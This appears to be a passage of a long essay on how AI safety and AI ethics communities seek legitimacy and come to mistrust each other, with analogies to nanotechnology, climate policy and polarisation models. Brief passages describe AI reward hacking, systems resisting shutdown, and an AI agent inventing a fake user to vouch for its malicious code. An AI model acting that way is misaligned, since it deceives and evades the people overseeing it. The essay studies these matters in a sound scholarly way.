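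Drexler responded by dropping the disputed word and renaming his goal "molecular manufacturing". He also asked for an independent scientific review. The National Research Council published something close to one in 2006, *A Matter of Size*, which concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would be able to do and recommended funding experiments that might show this. The report was more favourable than Smalley's verdict, but no large programme followed, and in 2017 Muehlhauser still found little funding or scientific interest.

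Losing the word "nanotechnology" may have hurt Drexler more than losing a field's name would have in an older science. Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, argues that nanotechnology was never really a new scientific field. If it was mainly a theme of science policy, the name was valuable because governments funded work under it. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, likewise treat whose research counts as nanotechnology as a political question that affects funding and law.

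### When climate policy avoided adaptation

People who worked on climate change excluded a subject, adaptation, rather than a person. Governments can cut emissions, or they can adapt to the effects of climate change with measures such as sea walls and hardier crops. Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007) described in *Lifting the Taboo on Adaptation* how policymakers and campaigners had treated adaptation with distaste since the early 1990s. Al Gore called it a kind of laziness in a 1992 book.

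Advocates of emissions cuts feared that talk of adaptation would make cuts seem unnecessary or hopeless. They had some reason to, because opponents of cuts recommended adaptation as an alternative. A researcher who studied sea walls could therefore sound like someone who wanted to keep burning coal. This fits the prediction that people disown those they might be mistaken for.

The rest of the argument fits climate science less well. By 1992 the field already had a United Nations panel and a treaty, so its members were protecting a political message more than seeking recognition. The exclusion was also milder than Drexler's, since the treaty mentioned adaptation and the panel kept assessing research on it.

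Even a mild taboo did some harm. Pielke and colleagues complained that the treaty process counted a measure as adaptation only if it responded to changes caused by greenhouse gases. In the Philippines, one of their examples, people pumped out so much groundwater that coastal land sank by centimetres a year, many times faster than the sea was rising. The residents needed protection from floods whatever the cause. But Pielke and colleagues advocated adaptation, so they may have overstated the taboo's strength.

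Adaptation became a respectable part of climate policy because of physical and political pressures, and people's manners had little to do with it. Past emissions had made some warming unavoidable, so cutting emissions was no longer enough. Poor countries, which had done least to cause the problem and were most exposed to it, demanded help and had votes in the negotiations. At the end of 2007, negotiators in Bali made adaptation one of the main subjects of the talks, and the 2015 Paris Agreement set a global goal for it. People could accept this and still argue for emissions cuts.

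Supporters of climate adaptation could point to actual floods, and many governments needed what they offered. Drexler had no molecular assembler to demonstrate, and no large group needed one. On this evidence, an excluded concern returns when its supporters have something to show and powerful people want what they offer, and better arguments may not be enough.

### Distant worries in engineering terms

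In 2016 AI safety researchers needed to impress machine-learning engineers more than any other outsiders, but they were having little success. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

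That year Amodei, Olah and colleagues, including Paul Christiano, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper is about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and its main example is a cleaning robot. The table lists the paper's five problems and the older worry each one resembles.

| Problem | In the cleaning robot | The older worry |
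|---|---|---|
| Side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route | A powerful system destroys whatever its goal doesn't mention |
| Reward hacking | It earns its reward for seeing no mess by closing its eyes | A system takes control of the signal that rewards it |
| Scalable oversight | It can't ask its owner about every object it might throw away | People can't check the work of a system more capable than they are |
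| Safe exploration | It tries a new way to mop and puts the wet mop in a socket | A system tries something that nobody can undo |
| Distributional shift | Habits it learned in an office are dangerous in a factory | A system that was safe in tests is not safe outside them |

Amodei and colleagues said that people could discuss accidents without extreme scenarios, which could make the discussion needlessly speculative. An engineer could work on any of the problems they described without having an opinion about superintelligence. Setting extreme scenarios aside is a mild form of boundary-work. It also meets Frickel and Gross's condition that newcomers present their ideas in terms that appeal to people already in the field.

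The new vocabulary had scientific advantages, since researchers can build a small robot that cheats and then try to stop it. But a robot that closes its eyes isn't trying to deceive anybody, and the paper barely covered systems that hide their aims or resist being switched off. It mentioned fairness and privacy as important, but as related subjects rather than as part of its own.

Christiano changed his language without giving up the worry, and ten years later he was publicly warning of an AI takeover. The 2016 paper was still sincere, as Tyndall was about steam engines, because the five problems are worth solving whether or not a takeover is likely.

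Later researchers have taken this further. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, presented at a sociology conference in August 2026, examines how technical experiments make speculative risks from rogue AI tangible. Drexler had nothing comparable to show Smalley, whereas these experiments reproduce the danger on a small scale, show that a behaviour can occur at all, or put a system under stress to see what it does.

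### A field outside the universities

While some researchers were explaining their worries in engineers' terms, the AI safety community was building its own channels for spreading its ideas. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied four of these channels and found that they reinforce each other: online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They give the hypothetical example of a computer science student who joins a reading group, follows the forums, takes the community's career advice and ends up building language models at a technology company, while still reading the forums in the evening. Recruits like this bring the community's ideas into their jobs.

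In Frickel and Gross's terms, forums and career advice are places where a movement meets recruits. Forecasts express a vague fear as a probability that a minister can cite in a speech. Prizes are open to anyone, so they attract people who would never have joined a movement.

Bioethics had filled a similar gap. According to Muehlhauser, American doctors' organisations left ethical questions to each doctor's conscience for most of the twentieth century. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. Philosophers and theologians took up the subject with perhaps $10 million to $20 million from foundations and other early funders, and courts and government commissions turned to them for expertise. By 1984, 84% of schools required such a course, and the newcomers had written the textbooks. The doctors had left the subject to others, and machine-learning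 researchers who dismissed alignment as fringe may have done the same.

The AI safety community gained speed by growing outside universities. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he said is like three years elsewhere. Non-profits could also fund work that public funders didn't want, and they avoided some of the pressure inside AI companies. A former OpenAI employee described a large internal review process in which most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was right.

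The harm from exclusion is harder for insiders to see. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods because they don't take part in the conferences where those methods appeared. Joining the Alignment Forum, one of the community's main venues, requires the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment research is not enough. Krueger once asked AI safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in ordinary venues, and one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

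Transformer concludes that the community gave up the legitimacy it would have inherited from academia. The outlet's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of the work it criticises, so the criticism does not come from a rival. But the loss is probably smaller than it was. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, and applications to MATS, a training programme for new researchers, have grown about twentyfold in three years. Researchers can also post a result on a forum when other engineers need it, then send it to a conference before a legislator relies on it.

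Another way to deal with an embarrassing connection is to keep quiet about it. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed recalls seeing forum posts that advised people not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. Ahmed also describes professors who accepted grants from the charitable fund of the collapsed cryptocurrency firm FTX without asking what ideas lay behind the money. These are recollections from an interview, and they don't show how often such things happen. Still, silence is a poor way to gain respectability, because people who discover the connection later will wonder what else they weren't told. Ahmed suggests disclosure rules like those for tobacco-funded research.

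Recognition has also made the community more vulnerable to harm from its own fringe. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes how AI safety insiders and the campaign group PauseAI condemned an attack by someone who apparently shared their fears. This is only weak evidence for the theory, because ordinary decency would also lead them to condemn an attack.

### From "safety" to "security"

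Official recognition gives a field money and access, and it lets ministers decide what the field covers. When the British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it described a remit ranging from bias and misinformation to the complete loss of human control. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

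Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. Both statements can be roughly true if it had done little work on bias before. The institute has continued to work on loss of control under its new name, and caught an AI agent inventing a second user to vouch for its malicious code. Work on discrimination is no longer officially part of its role. That work would still count as safety research under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, but meeting the definition doesn't provide money for testers.

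The American change went further. In March 2025, Will Knight reported in *Wired* that new instructions to the US AI Safety Institute's research partners no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and instead asked for work to reduce "ideological bias". In June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would test commercial systems for demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, study foreign rivals' systems, and resist what the government saw as burdensome foreign rules.

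Part of this was only a change of label, since Transformer describes Christiano as the renamed centre's head of safety. But researchers who want a government's attention can see which words it has removed. It helped to leave out "superintelligence" in 2016 because engineers found it embarrassing, and "bias" in 2025 because ministers did.

The renamings don't fit the argument about legitimacy perfectly, because politicians drew these boundaries for reasons of their own. Three days before Kyle's announcement, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety, so Britain had a diplomatic reason to replace the word "safety". Safety researchers only had to accept the narrower remit, without disowning anybody, and it is hard for an institute to refuse when it depends on a minister's budget.

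### Who has the stronger standing

By 2026 the AI safety community is in a stronger position with most of the people who hand out resources. It leads in philanthropic money, conference papers and influence on company safety frameworks. Governments also test for several of the dangers it studies, though they prefer to call this work security.

Existential risk from AI is less fully accepted as an academic subject. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on it and found a fragmented discussion and many bold claims, often with little support, even though the subject has moved from science fiction into policy debates. AI ethics still has its own peer-reviewed conferences and a longer history in universities, but these help it less when a government regards fairness as a political slogan.

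Some ethics researchers feel excluded from mainstream computer science as well. Hendrix interviewed Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited a special journal issue on power in AI after noticing that papers on the subject were struggling to get published. According to Metcalf, earlier reviewers had objected that such papers were too negative about the community or generalised too much about people. So the editors collected the papers, asked for the old reviews, and had the contributors review each other's papers. The study by Ahmed and colleagues appeared in that issue.

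The AI safety community did almost the same thing when academics thought it was fringe. Both groups believed that the usual reviewers would not judge them fairly, so each set up a venue with more sympathetic reviewers. Both also run the risk that these reviewers share the author's mistakes.

The theory fits these cases reasonably well, since it predicts that people who lose recognition will look for another way to get it. But the prediction isn't very precise, because any way of seeking recognition would fit it. Drexler changed his vocabulary and asked for a review, cryonicists built their own storage vessels, and ethics researchers published their own special issue.

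The legitimacy explanation predicts that a group with secure standing can ignore its rivals, while a group that is losing ground has to challenge them to be noticed. The difference that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found between ethics and safety papers fits this prediction, but the two sets of papers are not comparable enough to test it. A better test would compare what the same researchers write for different audiences. If the wish for recognition drives exclusion, a safety team should mention fairness less often in a proposal to a security agency than in a paper for an academic conference, even when the experiment is the same.

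## How disagreement turns into hostility

Researchers' wish for recognition can explain why they avoid a neighbouring group, but not why they come to see its members as dishonest or dangerous. The quarrels over AI since 2023 have involved disagreement, rivalry, mistrust and hostility, which are easy to confuse.

In May 2023, a group of scientists and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied the next day that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and questioned whether the risk from AI was as pressing as a pandemic or nuclear war.

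Rivals want something they can't all have, such as the limited seats at a summit. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) quotes a June 2023 passage in which the journal *Nature* insisted that meetings such as Britain's upcoming AI summit invite researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most at risk.

Mistrust means doubting a statement because of who makes it. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell said an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) presented a story about AI that "benefits the supporters of FLI".

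Hostile people want the other side to lose its money, members or reputation. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult". In 2019, a colleague at a research centre on existential risk called it "the devil". Torres strongly disagreed, but came to agree within months.

Competition doesn't have to lead to mistrust, or mistrust to hostility. Two rivals for a grant may trust each other's data completely, and someone can mistrust a company's research without wishing its staff any harm.

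### How mistrust keeps a disagreement going

People who trust each other's data can settle a question of fact by collecting more of it. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) show how this can fail even among honest people who share a goal and see all the same results. They define polarisation as groups holding stable, opposing beliefs. They adapted Zollman's model, in which doctors choose between two drugs.

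The model applies equally well to tests of AI systems. Suppose an established test catches 50% of deceptive AI systems. A new test catches 60%, but researchers know only that its rate is either 60% or 40%. Each researcher has a credence, from 0 to 1, that the new test is better. As with the drugs, only researchers with a credence above 0.5 try the new test and produce evidence about it.

Zollman's doctors took each other's results at face value. O'Connor and Weatherall's researchers trust a report less the further its source's credence lies from their own. If d is that distance and m is a mistrust factor, then

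certainty that the result is real = 1 − (d × m) × (1 − P),

where P is how likely the researcher thought that result before hearing of it, and d × m never counts as more than 1. Researchers are certain of their own results, since d is then 0. When d × m reaches 1, they are no surer than before, so the report has told them nothing. They then work out what they would believe if the result were real and if it were not, and take an average weighted by their certainty. Some algebra shows that their credence moves by a fraction 1 − (d × m) of the amount it would have moved with full trust.

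Suppose a researcher with a credence of 0.9 tries the new test on ten deceptive models and catches seven. A colleague with a credence of 0.3 hears about the result. Their credences differ by 0.6.

| Mistrust factor | Distance × factor | Colleague's new credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.2, counted as 1 | 0.30 (no change) |
| 2, without the limit of 1 | 1.2 | 0.26 |

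The colleague gives the evidence less weight when the factor is 1 and ignores it when the factor is 2. The last row uses another rule from the paper, in which people can be so suspicious that a report in favour of the new test lowers their opinion of the test.

Even people whose beliefs start close together can end up further apart. In one of O'Connor and Weatherall's examples, two researchers have confidence of 0.6 and 0.3 in a true claim, and both see the same result supporting it. The first, who produced the result, rises to 0.88, while the second discounts it and rises only to 0.45. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 0.3 to 0.43, so the second will discount the first's next result even more.

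Without mistrust, every simulated community eventually agreed, usually on the better option. When people ignored reports from those they mistrusted, 40% of communities agreed on the better option, 10% agreed on the worse one and 50% stayed divided. O'Connor and Weatherall warn that these percentages depend on the settings they tried. With a mistrust factor of 1, communities always agreed eventually but typically took two or three times as long. With a factor above 1, communities could stay divided permanently, and more mistrust left more people with the worse option.

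Everyone in the model sees everyone else's results, so the division doesn't come from a lack of contact. If the model is right about this, a joint conference for ethics and safety researchers would do little good for an audience whose members had already decided not to believe the speakers.

O'Connor and Weatherall's real-world example is Lyme disease, which the rheumatologist Allen Steere identified in the 1970s. By the 1990s, Steere was receiving death threats from patients after arguing that doctors were diagnosing Lyme too freely and giving antibiotics to people who didn't need them. Other doctors believed that the infection could persist for years and that long courses of antibiotics helped. Doctors on both sides seem to want to relieve their patients' suffering, and they read the same articles. But Steere's side thinks the others are quacks, and the others think his side is influenced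 by industry.

The model can explain the mistrust but not the death threats, because the researchers in it, unlike real people, never ask why anyone disagrees with them. A doctor who finds the evidence clear has to explain why a colleague rejects it, and incompetence and corruption are tempting explanations. This may be how mistrust turns into hostility, though neither the model nor the Lyme case proves it.

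### How unrelated beliefs form bundles

*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) extended the model to people who consider two or three unrelated questions at once. They judge a source by how far its beliefs are from their own on all the questions together, measured like the straight-line distance between two points on a map.

Suppose two researchers differ by 0.3 on the new test for deception and by 0.8 on whether data centres waste water, and the mistrust factor is 1.5. If they considered only their disagreement about the test, one researcher's report about it would have 55% of its full effect on the other. When they consider both questions, the distance between them is √(0.3² + 0.8²), or about 0.85. Multiplying this by 1.5 gives more than 1, so the disagreement about water leads each researcher to ignore the other's report about deception.

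In the simulations, people came to listen to the same few sources on every question, so their beliefs on different questions changed together. Their answers to unrelated questions were more strongly correlated than they would have been if people had judged sources on each question separately, although which answers went together was random. The correlation was strongest at moderate levels of mistrust. At high levels, communities considering two questions could split into four camps, one for each combination of answers.

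People who see such a bundle usually look for a common cause, such as an ideology or a personality type. Weatherall and O'Connor show that a bundle can form without one, though they don't deny that common causes exist. They also point out that the result depends on how people judge each other. If people judged each other instead by the question on which they agreed most, adding questions could only increase trust.

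### Two outlooks among 111 experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) offers some evidence on whether real AI experts hold such bundles. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses (about 10%). Respondents rated nine statements about AI and said how well they knew various technical terms.

Field found two outlooks. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

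These are clusters of beliefs rather than two camps of people. Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is fairly weak. Many respondents held beliefs from both clusters. About 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

The least concerned respondents also knew the least about safety research. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always just turn off an AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as survival. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

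Familiarity with safety research may make people more concerned, but the survey is weak evidence for this. People who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so concern could lead to familiarity. Only 23% of respondents, or about 25 people, knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and safety researchers were probably a good part of that group. If so, comparing the group with other respondents partly just shows that safety researchers worry about safety. The sample contained at most about ten safety researchers (9.3%), most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Their published average ratings are arithmetically possible with seven respondents, but not with eight, nine or ten.

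Field also ran an experiment that counts slightly against the explanation. Respondents read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article. None of the texts changed their opinions much. But a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for knowing the subject, and only 87 people got past this stage.

The results don't test Weatherall and O'Connor's model either. Someone who thinks AI will have no goals of its own has good reason to expect that people can switch it off, so these beliefs would be correlated even if everyone trusted each other. To test the model, researchers would need to ask the same experts about something unrelated, such as water use, and whether they believed results from people who disagreed with them.

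### The exchanges of 2023

The 2023 texts show what people say when they do distrust each other. On 28 March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), made broad claims about risk and asked whether people should automate every job, build nonhuman minds that might replace them, and risk losing control of civilisation. It said little about motives. Its statement that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions was about who has the right to decide.

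The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that companies were exploiting workers and taking data without permission, that synthetic media were spreading oppression and misleading people, and that a few firms were gaining too much power. They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" would make people trust chatbots too much and would shift responsibility from the builders to the machine.

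They also made claims about motives. They called longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, "a dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harm. They associated the institute with a vision of enhanced posthumans who colonise space, and said that many AI academics depended financially on Silicon Valley.

The two kinds of claim are independent. Workers who filter a chatbot's outputs can develop post-traumatic stress regardless of the institute's views about space. The statement's dismissal of "human-competitive intelligence" as hype looks mistaken now that AI agents can do programming tasks that take an expert hours, but this doesn't make longtermism a good guide to policy. The claims about motive also fit the publisher better than the more than 2,000 people who had signed. The statement expresses dismay that so many of them were computing professionals.

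Mistrust affected how Gebru and colleagues read one sentence in the letter, which said that society had paused other technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects". A footnote gave eugenics as an example, and they complained that this made eugenics sound only potentially harmful. The wording was careless, given what eugenicists did. But the letter presented eugenics as something society had been right to stop, and a friendlier reader might have asked for a correction.

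Still, Gebru and colleagues agreed with the letter that people need ways to tell real media from synthetic media and that technology executives shouldn't decide alone. They also wanted regulators to make companies document their training data and answer for their products. People can support all of these measures without settling whether AI could cause extinction.

The extinction statement of 30 May was a single sentence that described extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not mention motives. According to Goudarzi (2023), more than 350 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

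The reply published the next day asked whether the signatories thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, it argued, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Inferring beliefs from behaviour is a fair way to test sincerity, but it isn't conclusive. An executive might expect the danger to come with later systems, or think that closing one company would leave the field to less careful ones. The second excuse is convenient for the executive, so outsiders might want more than the executive's word for it.

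*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial *Nature* published in June, was mainly about the effects of talk of an all-powerful machine. It said such talk makes nations compete to build one, encourages investment, weakens the case for regulation, and lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Someone can accept this without thinking that any scientist lied. But the editorial also called such talk "fearmongering", which implies intent, and it offered no evidence of intent.

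In July, Price and Connelly replied in *Nature and the Machines* (2023) that *Nature* had not considered the consequences of being wrong. They argued that if extinction is even a modest possibility, mistakenly dismissing it is far worse than taking it too seriously. This answers the editorial's headline well but its other points less completely, since people could also be harmed if governments neglect present harms. Brauner and Chan were more conciliatory in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), arguing that the danger of a catastrophe was no reason to stop talking about present harms.

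Little of this hostility appeared in academic papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only 32 confrontational papers among more than 3,500. Open letters and editorials have to persuade a wide audience quickly, which favors accusations over longer arguments about probabilities.

### The critique of the ideologies behind AGI

Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", turned the charge about ideology into a theory. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, reports that in 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several of these movements look forward to a future in which technology transforms humanity, and many of the same people have belonged to more than one.

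Gebru and Torres set out the argument in full in 2024. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system meant to do almost anything, is risky because engineers test a product against a defined use, so nobody can properly test AGI. They recommend building systems for specific tasks instead. They also question the motives behind AGI, arguing that the wish to build it has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics and that prejudices from that tradition survive in the movement.

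Many people in the AI safety community would accept much of the claim about risk. They also say that current tests can't show that a very capable system is safe. They usually respond by testing general systems for particular dangers, such as help with weapons, though a system that passes may still fail in a way nobody thought to test.

There is some evidence for the claim about motives. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes the AI pioneer Richard Sutton as saying that "we should not resist succession" by AI, and reports that Google co-founder Larry Page has called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist". Some influential people seem willing to see machines replace humanity, and the public has good reason to know this.

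But the people Page calls speciesist are those who fear extinction. A label that covers both them and the people who welcome machine successors doesn't predict what either group will do about AI. Where an idea came from is also a poor test of whether it is true. Karl Pearson, whose correlation coefficient Field used, was a eugenicist, and nobody thinks this invalidates the survey. Gebru and Torres could reply that a goal, unlike a formula, can reflect its founders' prejudices. Their case is stronger when they can show such a prejudice affecting a particular system than when they rely only on where the goal came from.

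The acronym also implies that the movements' shared views have a common cause, which is unnecessary in Weatherall and O'Connor's model. People who read the same forums and distrust the same outsiders could come to share views on space, charity and AI without sharing one ideology. The movements do have historical links, though, so both explanations may be partly right.

### Misjudging one's own colleagues

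Even a critic who asks an effective altruist what the community thinks could get a wrong answer. In 2024 AE Studio, a company that researches alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend), surveyed about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers. It asked them what they believed and what they thought their community believed.

The effective altruists predicted that more than 40% of their peers would agree that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, but only about 25% did. They also expected their peers to find AI and other existential risks the most promising causes, but these came behind global health and animal welfare. Alignment researchers similarly thought their colleagues saw progress in AI's capabilities as incompatible with progress in alignment, but most leaned towards seeing the two as compatible. They also wrongly thought that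 most of their colleagues expected AGI within five years. The survey is from 2024, so those expectations have probably changed. The researchers did accurately predict which research directions their colleagues favoured.

Both samples were volunteers, recruited mainly through posts on two online forums. If these volunteers were unusual, some predictions that were wrong about them may have been right about the wider community. AE Studio also didn't ask anyone about AI ethics researchers, so the surveys don't measure how badly respondents misjudge that group, though it would be surprising if people understood strangers better than colleagues.

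Such mistakes could make polarisation worse. The researchers in O'Connor and Weatherall's model know each other's credences exactly. Suppose a researcher with a credence of 0.3 and a mistrust factor of 2 hears a report from a colleague with a credence of 0.5. The report should have 60% of its full effect, but it has none if the listener wrongly places the colleague at 0.9. People who argue in public often have the strongest views, so a listener who knows the other side only through its open letters could easily make this mistake.

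### Charges among people who fear extinction

The quarrel intensified again in September 2026. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) traces this to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, then gave a personal estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction within a decade. Franzen disagreed about the danger and was more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill others. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed.

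In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) answered this kind of charge by pointing out that company heads were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts without company ties are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere and didn't start as marketing, though companies may still gain from it now.

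The day after Coxon resigned, Dan Hendrycks questioned the motives of some people at AI companies. Hendrycks takes the risk of extinction seriously, and he directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns about utilitarians at these companies, who think the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, whoever enjoys it. He says they imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it.

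In Hendrycks's argument, the claim about motives is part of the claim about risk. If the builders of a powerful system would accept human extinction for the sake of happy machines, their values are themselves a danger. A safety researcher's motives don't matter in the same way when they report that a model cheats on tests, because others can rerun the tests. Hendrycks's argument needs evidence about particular people. Utilitarianism could lead someone to accept extinction, but the utilitarians at a company may not have drawn that conclusion or may lack the power to act on it. Sutton's remark shows that the view exists, but not how common it is among decision-makers at AI companies.

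*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post on the effective altruists' own forum, called Hendrycks's essay well informed and said effective altruists needed to be ready to answer it, though the poster had earlier complained about unfair stereotypes of the movement. Commenters were more critical. One objected that Hendrycks rejects impartial concern for everyone because it leads to an unwelcome conclusion, and noted that slave owners would have found its conclusions unwelcome too. Another attacked "eigenism", the view Hendrycks prefers, by asking whether the idea that people should care more about those closely connected to them would justify sexism or racism. Both objections are to the argument, so Hendrycks could answer them without proving anyone's good character.

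In November, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) made the related charge, in the same magazine, that the movement is too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI. Torres has also called effective altruism a danger, so people who disagree about much else now criticize the same movement. According to *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026), Torres was by then founding an institute to oppose the ideologies in the acronym.

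Hostility to effective altruism has also spread to people with quite different aims. Mathur reports that on 16 September an X account linked to the US Department of War posted that the country "will NEVER be an effective altruist country", over a photo of President Trump. Once a label has become an insult, the people who made it one can't control who uses it or against whom.

### When confrontation helps

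Calls for civility can favour people who already have a say in decisions. Gebru and colleagues named several groups who had no say, including migrants who face digital border controls, artists whose work companies had used, and gig workers. A polite letter might have raised the same points, but newspapers might not have reported it.

Anger can also be a clue that colleagues have overlooked a harm. *Abstracted Away* (Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, 2026) describes a university assignment in which students predicted insurance risk from medical records. The students had to remove patients who differed too much from the average. The assignment included a discussion question about how this might affect such patients, then continued unchanged. The three researchers recognised themselves in the kinds of people they were removing from the data. At the time they attributed their unease to inexperience,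 but they now recommend treating such feelings as signals of real harm.

Their evidence is their own experience, drawn from 16 hours of recorded discussion, so it can't show how common such experiences are. The unease still pointed to something anyone can measure, which is how often the finished model gets the deleted patients' risk wrong.

Confrontation can also expose the interests of the people involved. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about $4.2 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. Elon Musk, who signed the pause letter, had earlier left OpenAI, the maker of GPT-4, on bad terms. Readers weighing a proposal that would have held OpenAI back were entitled to know these facts, but the facts had no bearing on whether more powerful systems would be dangerous.

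A field sometimes needs mistrust. O'Connor and Weatherall give the example of a research committee that American tobacco companies set up in 1954, which selectively published misleading results. In their own model, everyone is honest, so ignoring evidence can only do harm. In a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, one participant always produces biased results, and the community does much better if the others can learn to discount those results.

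Confrontation is most useful when the accused has something to gain, controls evidence that others can't check, and has withheld or distorted some of it. The accusation should be specific enough to be disproved. A critic can name a payment, a missing group of patients or an unpublished test, and the accused can produce the records. An accusation against everyone who holds a certain belief is much harder to answer, because their critics already distrust any evidence they offer.

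O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that scientists distrust sources whose results persistently differ from most other sources' results, rather than people whose beliefs differ from their own. If a company keeps finding its models safer than outside testers do, even someone who shares the company's view of the future has reason to discount its next report. The rule would fail if most sources had the same bias, for instance because the same industry paid for them all.

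## Attempts to work together

While some people attacked each other's motives, others looked for ways to cooperate. They have tried redefining what separates the camps, sharing conferences and reports, arguing under agreed rules, and signing political statements together. Each approach requires people to give something up, but not their views on which harms to prioritize.

| Design | What people worried about advanced AI give up | What people worried about present harms, or doubtful about extinction, give up |
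|---|---|---|
| Redrawing the line | Putting the distant future first in public | Calling the other concern a distraction |
| Shared venues and reports | Part of the programme | Part of the programme, and often the choice of topics |
| Structured disagreement | Many hours, and vague warnings | Many hours, and dismissal without a number |
| Political coalitions | Wording their allies won't accept | Wording their allies won't accept |

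### Drawing the line somewhere else

Seth Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, thought "presentists" and "futurists" were having the wrong argument. He noticed two sorts of people in each camp. Some futurists want to build a machine with general intelligence because it would be a great intellectual achievement, while others care about future generations and think AI could decide their fate. Some presentists simply prefer real systems to speculation, while others worry about what those systems do to people. Baum proposed dividing people instead into "intellectualists", who develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who develop it for its effects on society. Societalists from both camps could then work together.

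He suggested three joint projects. The groups could make it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, starting with issues like discrimination and self-driving cars because most AI researchers work on near-term systems. They could do technical research that is useful at any level of capability, such as work on the problems Amodei and colleagues illustrated with a cleaning robot. And they could support near-term policies that bring AI experts into government, where the experts would still be useful when more advanced systems arrived.

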